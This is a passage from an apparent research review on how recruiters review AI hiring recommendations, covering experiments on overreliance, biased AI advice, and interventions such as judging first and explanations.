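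For other values of a above 1, setting the posterior equal to C gives the lower cut-off s*, where s*/(1 − s*) = (C/(1 − C))^(1/(a−1)). Joint accuracy is then 1 − s*^a. An AI working alone would return yes for every score above 0.5 and be right with probability 1 − 0.5^a. With C = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Precision a | Accuracy of AI alone | Lower cut-off s* | Share of candidates the recruiter checks | Joint accuracy |
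|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | none | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 0.200 | 60% | 96.0% |
| 2.5 | 82.3% | 0.284 | 39% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.333 | 26% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.414 | 6% | 98.8% |

When a rises from 2 to 2.5, the AI improves by seven percentage points, but joint accuracy falls slightly because the recruiter checks far fewer candidates. This is the effect in Dell'Acqua's title. But most of the fall in joint accuracy happens earlier, between a useless AI and a moderately good one, because a recruiter without useful advice checks everybody and is never wrong.

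In this model, the recruiter and the AI together are never less accurate than the AI alone. A recruiter who makes the effort to check a recommendation always judges it correctly, so they never override a right one (f is zero), and any correction improves accuracy. The recruiter catches 84% of the AI's mistakes at a = 2 and 61% at a = 5. The model can explain why a team with a better tool might do worse than a team with a poorer one, but not why a team would do worse than its own tool.

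Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is a simplification to assume checking always gives the right answer, and expects the core tension to survive without that assumption. It does, but it can become very small. Suppose checking gives the right answer 90% of the time and lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.1, so that the recruiter checks the same candidates as before. Joint accuracy then starts at 90% with a useless AI, dips to about 89.5% as the AI improves, and reaches 91.8% at a = 2.5.

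The model's accuracy figures also leave out the recruiter's effort. In the original version, subtracting that effort leaves the recruiter with 0.80 per candidate at a = 1, 0.84 at a = 2, 0.88 at a = 2.5 and 0.91 at a = 3, so the recruiter is always better off with the more precise AI. An employer would prefer the less precise one only if wrong decisions harmed the employer much more, relative to the recruiter's time, than they harmed the recruiter.

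A second result in the paper is that algorithm aversion improves decisions, because a recruiter who underrates the AI checks more often. Dell'Acqua notes that this result also assumes recruiters make no mistakes when they put in effort, which rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than an overconfident recruiter. The experiment turned out to be close to such a case.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

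Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, with instructions to judge only maths ability. The CVs came from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so each decision could be marked right or wrong against the person's real score, which is rarely possible in hiring.

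Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI, and the other three had tools that were right about 75%, about 85% and 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was. The 85% tool was the best that some 400 software engineers had produced in an earlier experiment, and the 75% tool combined two middling entries. Recruiters judged the first four CVs without AI and the next eight with it, and received feedback on all twelve. Only their decisions on the last 32 CVs counted. After Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained.

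The figures below add the paper's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI, after adjustment for differences between the recruiters.

| Arm | Decisions that agreed with the tool | Right decisions | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% tool | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% tool | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always-right tool | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique on his blog, Jason Collins (2024) calls the same accuracy figures for the first three arms about equal. Accuracy differed by one percentage point between recruiters with the 75% tool and those with the 85% tool, a gap that chance could easily account for (p = 0.52). The contrast is stronger on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the 75% tool scored about 7.4 on that scale and those with the 85% tool about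 7.2 (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

Popular accounts of this result claim more than the tables support. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% tool did slightly better than those without AI on both measures, though not by enough to rule out chance. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute at Dell'Acqua's own institution, calls the results "clear and striking" without giving the size of the gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also treats it as settled that the better tool led to worse performance.

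The evidence on effort is better but doesn't quite support the paper's title either. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 1.4 seconds less on each CV than recruiters without AI, well within the margin of error, and the number of clicks hardly differed between groups. The 75% tool had a clearer effect, adding ten seconds per CV. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that a mediocre tool slows recruiters down than that a good one reduces their effort. In the paper's model, a recruiter with no useful advice works hardest, but the recruiters without AI took a third less time than those with the 75% tool. Weighing up a recommendation takes time, but that should also have slowed the recruiters with the 85% tool.

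Recruiters with the 75% tool roughly matched its accuracy, but those with the 85% tool finished more than ten points below it. To lose that much, they must have overridden about one in eight of its right recommendations, and more if they caught any of its mistakes. Combining their accuracy with the agreement rate suggests that they overrode about 52% of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones. That made them 2.4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, when they needed to be 5.7 times as likely to match the tool. These rates are rough. The same calculation implies that recruiters caught 95% of the 75% tool's mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own.

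Recruiters using the always-right tool overrode it about 15% of the time, and every override was a mistake. They had been told the tool was right in more than 99% of cases and had seen it work during the practice round. Collins concludes that recruiters with good tools relied on them too little, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

That conclusion is reasonable for the task Dell'Acqua set. The recruiters were less accurate than either imperfect tool, and they probably had no relevant information that the tools lacked, since the CVs and the tools drew on the same survey and the instructions told recruiters to consider only maths. A recruiter who has interviewed the candidates may have relevant information that a tool lacks.

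Dell'Acqua attributes most of the benefit of the 75% tool to experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. With the always-right tool, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points, less than the 16.8 gained by the others. He suggests that experienced recruiters were more willing to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is flawed but hurts when it is perfect. This explanation is plausible, but the estimates for the less experienced recruiters, who were the smaller group, are too imprecise to establish it.

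Collins has two further doubts. One is about the outcome measure, because the 75% tool convincingly beats the 85% tool only when the measure includes confidence. He understood that the study's advance registration highlighted this measure, but he couldn't check because the registration was under embargo. Dell'Acqua says he registered both measures. Either way, an employer mostly needs the interview decision to be right, and the paper doesn't report how the tools alone would have scored on the confidence scale.

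The other doubt is about how the instructions described the tools to recruiters. They said the 85% tool performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% tool performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Several other phrases also differed. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If the wording made recruiters careless, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more modestly. He would like to see a replication that mixes the phrases. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear, but is more hopeful that the difference in time would remain. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2026 article with Dell'Acqua as lead author, still cites the experiment as a 2022 working paper.

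### Formulas and judgement in personnel selection

Psychologists compared recruiters' judgement with simple formulas long before employers had AI. They call it mechanical prediction when a fixed rule combines the information about an applicant, such as test scores and interview ratings, and holistic prediction when a person combines it in their head. A mechanical rule can be as simple as adding up the scores.

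Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that had combined information about applicants both mechanically and holistically. Mechanical predictions correlated 0.44 on average with later job performance, and holistic ones 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For promotion the figures were 0.42 and 0.36, and for performance in training 0.31 and 0.16. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer accepts 30% of applicants, combining the information holistically loses about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the selection process would otherwise bring.

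The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and in many of the studies they had more information about the applicants than the formula used. This weakens the argument that reviewers improve accuracy because they have information the formula lacks. Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues review suggests that inconsistency is a large part of the problem, because people give the same fact more weight for one applicant than for another. A formula built from an expert's own past judgements usually predicts better than the expert because it applies the same weights every time. The insights that experts add beyond such formulas tend to improve predictions little or not at all.

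The studies are old and mostly small, and under the strictest statistical correction the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. They also compared people with formulas and didn't test people reviewing a formula's advice. *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing this. In it, 269 online participants with hiring experience predicted the performance of 40 applicants from two test scores and an interview rating. Participants who relied on their own judgement had an average correlation of 0.16. Those who could see and adjust an algorithm's prediction reached 0.28, and the algorithm alone reached 0.36.

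Adjusting the algorithm's predictions made them worse, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, and again the participants had no information that the algorithm lacked. But employers cannot always use the algorithm alone. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that practitioners seldom use mechanical methods, despite the evidence. A later overview, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer's *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, finds that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they keep some control over the decision. If recruiters would otherwise ignore the tool, letting them adjust its predictions is a clear improvement. A compromise, in which participants chose the formula's weights themselves and then had to stick to them, did even better, reaching 0.31.

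Research on selection suggests another way to use what recruiters know. According to Kuncel and colleagues, people are good at gathering information but much worse at combining it. Many of the formulas in their studies used interview ratings and other scores from human assessors. In the payroll example, the recruiter could ask every candidate the same question about shift pay, score the answers, and let the rule combine that score with everything else. The recruiter's private information would then carry the same weight in every case, and nobody would need to decide when to override the rule.

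### Combinations of people and AI in other work

Recruiting resembles other fields in this respect. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The average performance of combinations was roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above that of people alone, but 0.23 below that of whichever did better alone, people or AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

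Results varied by type of task. In decisions between fixed options, as in screening, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.27. In tasks such as writing or making images, they performed better by 0.19, although this gain was not statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a larger difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the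 two together 90%.

The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, so reviewers could improve accuracy only if the share of its mistakes they corrected was more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers they spoiled. The people identifying birds raised accuracy to 90%, which means they corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes and spoiled few of its right answers. Those checking hotel reviews spoiled more answers than they corrected. It is hard for a recruiter to know which task reading CVs resembles, but Dell'Acqua's evidence suggests it is closer to checking hotel reviews.

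*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the better of the two working alone, the combinations did worse by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI. The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small, but a second AI model found no errors in the figures extracted from a sample of 30 papers.

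Both analyses set a strict standard by comparing the combination of person and AI with whichever scored higher alone in each experiment. Luck slightly inflates that higher score, and an employer often doesn't know in advance whether its recruiters or its tool will be more accurate. Most experiments with generative AI don't show this either, since only 54 of the 451 in the new analysis could be used to compare the combination with AI alone. A vendor may show that recruiters do better with a tool than without it, but that is easier to show and doesn't establish whether they do better than the tool alone.

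In the newer analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole task. The earlier analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer result is a correlation across very different studies, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. But it agrees with the older finding that people contribute more to hiring by gathering information than by combining it.

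## Experiments in which people review biased recommendations

A biased tool makes more mistakes at the expense of one group, and employers often count on reviewers to notice and correct this. Two large experiments suggest that reviewers are poor at it. In one, members of the public followed a biased AI closely. In the other, HR professionals and bankers paid the AI little attention, but its bias still affected their choices, as did their own biases.

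### Four equal candidates and one to leave out

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) paid 575 people in the US to screen CVs with and without advice from a simulated AI. For each job, participants read a short description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. The experiment used eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight poorly paid jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, which the researchers call high-status and low-status jobs.

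Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two were White, the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and all were men. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, a separate group of 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They signalled race through names and memberships, such as membership of a Black student union. The fifth candidate's CV was for a different job, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, each participant had in effect decided which of four equally good candidates to leave out.

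The AI gave each candidate a green tick or a red cross. It ticked one White and one non-White candidate when its advice was neutral, and both candidates from one group and neither from the other when its advice was severely biased. To make the moderately biased advice realistic, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred White candidates when matching CVs to these jobs, then used the same rates or reversed them. Each participant first completed a scenario without advice, then three more in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice.

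After the researchers also removed scenarios affected by an error in the recommendations, they had 1,526 scenarios from 528 participants. The table shows the estimated share of scenarios in which most of the candidates chosen were White (two of the three). People with no racial preference would choose a White majority half the time.

| Advice | AI favours White candidates, high-status jobs | Participants choose a White majority, high-status jobs | AI favours White candidates, low-status jobs | Participants choose a White majority, low-status jobs |
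|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, participants choosing for high-status jobs followed it about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, they chose candidates from each group at rates very close to the AI's. The evidence is stronger for severe bias, where every comparison with neutral or no advice was statistically significant, than for moderate bias, where five of the eight comparisons were.

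These figures are easier to compare with other hiring data as selection rates. In 100 high-status scenarios, there are 200 qualified White candidates and 200 qualified non-White candidates. With severe bias towards White candidates, participants chose about 190 of the White candidates and 110 of the others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias, they chose about 175 and 125, a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio could not have fallen below 0.5, because a participant who chose three qualified candidates had to include at least one from each group. A recruiter with only two interview places could have followed the AI's recommendations completely and chosen nobody from the group it rejected.

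### Following advice when the candidates are tied

Participants lost nothing by following the AI, because the four candidates were equally good. Even someone who thought the AI was only slightly better than chance would have had no reason to ignore it. The 90% figure therefore shows that people gave the advice some weight, but not how much. A recruiter who would never pass over a clearly better candidate because the AI recommended someone else could have made the same choices.

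The researchers could have tested this by having the AI sometimes recommend the fifth candidate, but it never did. Advice that is wrong about candidates' abilities can do harm. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, which covers another personnel selection experiment, reports in its title that wrong advice did harm and that explanations did not reduce it.

Ties still matter a great deal in hiring. If 30 people apply for ten interviews, the tenth and eleventh best are often hard to tell apart, and a biased tool can settle many such cases in favour of the same group. This harms only the rejected applicants. The employer gets equally good employees either way, so their later performance would not reveal the bias.

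Actual hiring tools may be less biased than the simulated one. The rates for moderate bias came from three language models that ranked CVs with many different names but only a few work histories. When CVs are that similar, a tiny preference can decide the ranking. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models and reports a much smaller gap for the only one from 2023, which favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in callbacks. Roy and colleagues, described earlier, found little or no bias linked to names. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a biased tool than of how biased actual tools are.

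Not all the participants were recruiters. When asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing employees, 39% said "a small amount", the most common answer. They earned $8.65 however well they chose, and nobody's job depended on the result. Recruiters might take more care over a real vacancy, or less if they had 400 CVs to get through. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the experiment, but this is weak evidence about people who screen CVs for a living. Kaya and Bogers, who cite the experiment, studied working recruiters at Jobindex instead of repeating it.

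### The association test and what participants thought of the AI

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and faces or names into paired categories. If someone sorts faster when "White" shares a response key with "high status" than when "Black" does, researchers infer that the person associates White people with high status. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

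Participants who took the test first made fewer stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13 percentage points higher. In comparisons between White and Asian candidates, the difference appeared in low-status jobs, where their preference for Asian candidates was about 13 points lower. Wilson and colleagues conclude that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI.

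The results don't fully support that conclusion. Overall, the order of the tasks significantly affected how much participants' choices depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant, so the 13 points are a trend. The effect also didn't detectably depend on the AI's advice. The test seems to have made people's choices less stereotypical in general, which would help against an AI that reinforces stereotypes but could add to the bias of one that reverses them. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so perhaps any reminder about stereotypes would have worked as well.

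Participants' stated beliefs about race and status did not help predict how they responded to the advice, and neither did how much they had heard about AI in hiring. But those who thought the AI's recommendations were good or important tended to follow them more. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority for a high-status job when the AI was severely biased against White candidates than when they had no advice.

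Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias in the other direction changed them by 49. The researchers suggest that these participants may have recognised the familiar pattern and discounted it. But participants gave their opinions after making their choices, so some may have been describing what they had done. The analysis was also exploratory, meant to find patterns worth testing later.

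### HR professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with people who make such decisions at work, 706 HR professionals and 705 bankers in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

The researchers had earlier asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each HR professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to "hire". The HR professionals knew each person's gender, age, nationality, education and income, along with an "interview" score based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. They earned more if the people they chose had solved more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and earned more if the borrowers had paid back more in a separate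 game.

About a third of the participants decided alone. The rest also saw grades from an AI that the researchers had trained on the results of the sums or the lending game. One version used gender and nationality to predict performance, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" version used neither. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

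Participants took little notice of either the fair AI or the discriminatory one, and were no more likely to follow the fair one. Even when the AI strongly preferred one candidate, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

In hiring, this cost them money. The people HR professionals chose on their own had solved an average of 59.1 sums, no better than a random choice, and those they chose with either version of the AI had solved 59.9. If they had always followed the fair AI, the average would have been 61.2, and with the discriminatory one 64.8. The researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on, so these figures may overstate the AI's performance. Still, the HR professionals had a financial incentive to follow the discriminatory AI, even though it gave an advantage to men and Germans.

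Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, who had about a 54% chance of being chosen over otherwise similar men. This preference came from the hiring decisions, as the bankers did not discriminate significantly by gender or nationality. Yet the HR professionals had leaned towards men when asked beforehand what kind of candidate they favoured. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared, which improved men's chances of being chosen.

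An earlier conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, states that the discriminatory AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The more cautious analysis in the 2025 report finds that this AI also reduced the disadvantage for men, and that a bias against women appeared only among male participants. The 2025 analysis is probably safer to rely on because it is more detailed.

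German participants favoured German candidates when they decided alone, and the fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not correct this. The discriminatory AI increased discrimination against Italian candidates, even among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against them without it, and even though it gave nationality much less weight than gender. The published estimates of the AI's effects on discrimination combine HR professionals and bankers, so the effects in hiring alone could be larger or smaller.

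When asked how important each characteristic was, only 17% of participants called gender irrelevant and only 10% said the same of nationality, although the job was adding up numbers. Those who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, by about as much with the AI as without it. This eased one of the researchers' worries, that people might use a fair AI to discriminate more precisely. But it also means that the AI's advice did not weaken the influence of people's existing preferences.

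It is less clear whether people followed the AI more when its bias matched their preferences. Its bias towards men affected male participants more than female ones, which fits that idea. For nationality, the report is inconsistent, stating in one place that the AI influenced Germans more and in another that it changed Italians' choices more.

Participants had little insight into how the AI influenced them. HR professionals reported relying on it more than bankers did, and rated it fairer and more accurate, but these answers did not predict whether an individual had followed it. Participants also rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the other version, despite the researchers' warning.

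The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Most were positive about using AI at work, especially to process data, but thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and doubted that it could assess interviews. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and one asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, pointing out that a bank exists to make money. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that nobody told them how their decisions turned out.

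Comments from thirteen volunteers suggest a reason why the warning had so little effect, though they cannot represent the other 1,398 participants. The researchers had told people that an AI discriminated but not what to do about it, and were paying them for performance. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers guidelines on when to override the AI, and data on their own performance and possible biases.

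### Reviewers who corrected part of the bias

Earlier experiments had more mixed results. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to read eight short biographies and pick the four people with a particular occupation, such as the surgeons from a mix of surgeons and physicians. Each occupation had as many women as men. The researchers knew everyone's real occupation, so they could measure bias as the difference between the share of women in the target occupation whom participants picked and the same share for men.

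Without advice, participants found women more often than men among paralegals, by 9 percentage points, and among teachers, by 10. With advice from a neural network, these gaps fell to 3 and 2 points and were no longer significant, although the network alone had a gap of 11 points for paralegals. A simpler model, which relied on the words in each biography, was more biased. Its gap for paralegals was 23 points, and participants who saw its advice had a gap of 15. It also found male surgeons more often than female ones by 16 points, as did participants who saw its advice, compared with 6 points for participants without advice.

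Participants corrected some of the simpler model's bias on paralegals but none on surgeons. Depending on the occupation, they accepted 70% to 81% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 50% to 66% of the network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simpler model's choices made more sense to people. But participants did better overall with its advice, finding 66% to 75% of the right people, compared with 61% to 70% with the network's, so an employer that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the tool that led to more biased decisions.

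The network's recommendations may have contributed less to the smaller gaps than it seems, because participants who received random recommendations also had smaller gaps for paralegals and teachers (7 and 3 points, neither significant). Any advice, even useless advice, might disrupt people's usual way of choosing. But random advice didn't reliably reduce bias, since the gap in favour of male surgeons rose to 13 points.

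In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) let people adjust an AI's scores instead of just accepting or rejecting its choices. Their 260 German-speaking participants, most of them with no experience in HR, reviewed eight applicants for a management job and eight for a software job. Each Turkish applicant had an equally qualified German counterpart. The unbiased version of the AI gave the two nearly the same score, while the biased version scored the Turkish applicant ten points lower.

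Participants changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, tending to raise the Turkish applicants' scores and lower the German applicants' scores. Compared with the changes people made to the unbiased scores, these corrections closed about four points of the ten-point gap on average. The effect on applicants might have been smaller still, because the AI's final shortlist excluded the Turkish applicants however participants changed the scores, and participants could only say whether they were satisfied with it.

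About 60% of the participants who saw biased scores did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly. Those who noticed made more corrections, but they may have discovered the bias while adjusting scores, which requires comparing the applicants' qualifications.

People can also react against advice that favours a minority. In the experiment reported in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, participants without advice chose many candidates of foreign origin, but people were less likely to choose such a candidate when the AI recommended them. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion. If they are right, an employer that introduced a tool to increase diversity could reduce it instead. In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) studied recruiting managers and diversity at a large company with many sites,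 rather than in a laboratory. Wilson and colleagues list this study among studies with conflicting findings on whether people reduce an AI's bias or add to it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what reviewers knew about the candidates and how they could respond to the AI.

| Experiment | What reviewers knew | How they could respond | What happened to the AI's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
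| Wilson and colleagues | Four equally good CVs | Choose three of five candidates | Most of it passed into their choices |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Six facts, and a warning if the AI was discriminatory | Choose one of two candidates | Some passed into their choices, alongside their own bias |
| Peng and colleagues, neural network | A biography with clues to the right answer | Choose four of eight people | Little remained |
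| Peng and colleagues, simpler model | The same | The same | Some remained for paralegals and all of it for surgeons |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Qualifications and a score for each applicant | Move the score up or down | They closed about four points of a ten-point gap |

Reviewers seem to need a specific reason to disagree with the AI. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment they had none, because each recommendation was reasonable on its own. The Germans who reviewed scores also saw equally good applicants, but careful reviewers could notice two people with the same experience and different scores, then correct part of the difference without rejecting anybody. Recruiters can't compare applicants this way if they see only ticks and crosses, or a slate with no scores.

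A more severe bias leaves more for reviewers to correct, but this doesn't fully explain Peng and colleagues' results. If participants' gap for paralegals had been halfway between each model's gap and their own, it would have been 16 points with the simpler model and 10 with the neural network. The actual gaps were 15 and 3, close to the halfway estimate for the simpler model but far below it for the neural network. The way people responded to each model must therefore have mattered as well as the size of its bias.

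The evidence on reviewers' own preferences is inconsistent. In the German experiment, people with more negative attitudes towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias against them, but attitudes were only weakly related to how much people changed the scores. Wilson and colleagues found no effect of racial beliefs on how people responded to the advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, preferences clearly influenced whom people chose, with or without AI. An employer therefore can't assume that unprejudiced reviewers will correct a biased tool, or that using a fair tool will prevent biased choices.

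The bias is also very hard to see in a single decision. If an unbiased tool has to recommend two of four equally good candidates, two White and two Black, it can choose six different pairs, two of which are people of the same race. It would therefore give the same kind of recommendation as Wilson and colleagues' severely biased tool one time in three. Each participant saw severely biased advice only once, so most had little reason to suspect anything.

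Bias is much easier to detect for someone who sees many decisions. An unbiased tool would recommend both White candidates one time in six, so the chance of it doing this three times in a row is 1 in 216. A recruiter who handles one vacancy a month may never notice such a run, especially if the candidates' races are less obvious than in an experiment. An employer that compares the tool's recommendations across all its vacancies could find the pattern within weeks, before any reviewer had a reason to override a particular recommendation.

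## Tests of changes to how people review

Employers can change what reviewers see, when they see it and what they must do before agreeing with the tool. Researchers have tested several such changes, often with students or in work other than hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruiting, recommends comparing people working alone, people who see an AI's prediction, and people who also see the reasons for the prediction. It also advises checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups than for others. Most experiments so far make only some of these comparisons.

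### Judging the candidate before seeing the AI's advice

A reviewer who sees an AI score of 92 before assessing a candidate may look for reasons to agree with it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If reviewers must record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, their first judgement is independent of it, and they can look again wherever the two disagree.

"Cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people's automatic agreement, for example by asking for their judgement first, has a mixed record outside hiring. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reviews research in which forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three forms of it failed in an experiment with 373 participants on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard about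 problems.

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested the idea in hiring. In each of five rounds, their 122 participants, mostly students, listened to recordings of about a minute each and chose a sales manager from six applicants. One group saw an automated ranking first, another saw it after making a provisional choice, and a third never saw one. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the time they took. Those who made a provisional choice first were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew more.

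The ranking was always right, so the experiment could not show whether judging first helps people resist wrong advice. The task was also easy enough that most participants in every group chose one of the best applicants in the later rounds. Judging first probably took no extra time only because there were just six applicants. A recruiter who had to judge 400 CVs before seeing a ranking would lose most of the time the ranking saves, so judging first is more practical for a shortlist.

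It could also make some reviewers worse, because people who have written down an opinion may defend it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better imperfect tool already lost more accuracy by overriding correct recommendations than by accepting wrong ones.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation should help a reviewer notice when the AI has a bad reason for its advice, but it can do this only if checking it is easier than judging the candidate from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when this condition was met.

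*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, by Cecil and colleagues, reports the most direct tests in CV screening. Participants judged whether each of 16 applicants met the criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Half did, and 75% of the AI's advice was right. Some participants also saw either a heatmap, which shaded the words the AI treated as important, or bar charts of how fully the applicant met each criterion. The bar charts should have made some mistakes obvious, because an applicant with a full green bar for every criterion would almost certainly be suitable.

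| Explanation | Right decisions, no advice | Right decisions, advice only | Right decisions, advice and explanation | Right decisions when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 62.1% |
| Bar charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |

The last column combines participants who saw explanations with those who saw only the advice. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the three experiments. No group scored as high as the 75% that participants would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. They overrode 61% to 63% of the wrong recommendations and 22% to 23% of the right ones, so they were about 2.7 or 2.8 times as likely to override a wrong one. To score above 75%, they needed to be more than three times as likely, because the tool was right three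 times as often as it was wrong.

With bar charts, participants who received wrong advice were also more confident in their decisions than those who received none. These participants were students, but their inexperience probably doesn't explain the results. In another experiment in the series, 242 HR employees made the right decision 56% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 68% for those without advice.

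Explanations can make a tool seem clearer without making it easier to understand. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds of explanation. Managers rated the explained versions as more helpful and trustworthy, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but their answers to five factual questions about the dashboard mostly did not improve. Among managers who knew little about AI, "what if" explanations, which describe what would change a ranking, reduced the average number of correct answers from 2.9 to 2.4.

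Managers who rated their knowledge of AI highly did improve, from 2.0 right answers to 3.4, when the dashboard listed the most important features. Their starting score was unusually low, so some of the gain may be a return to a normal score. The experiment measured only understanding and did not ask managers to choose applicants.

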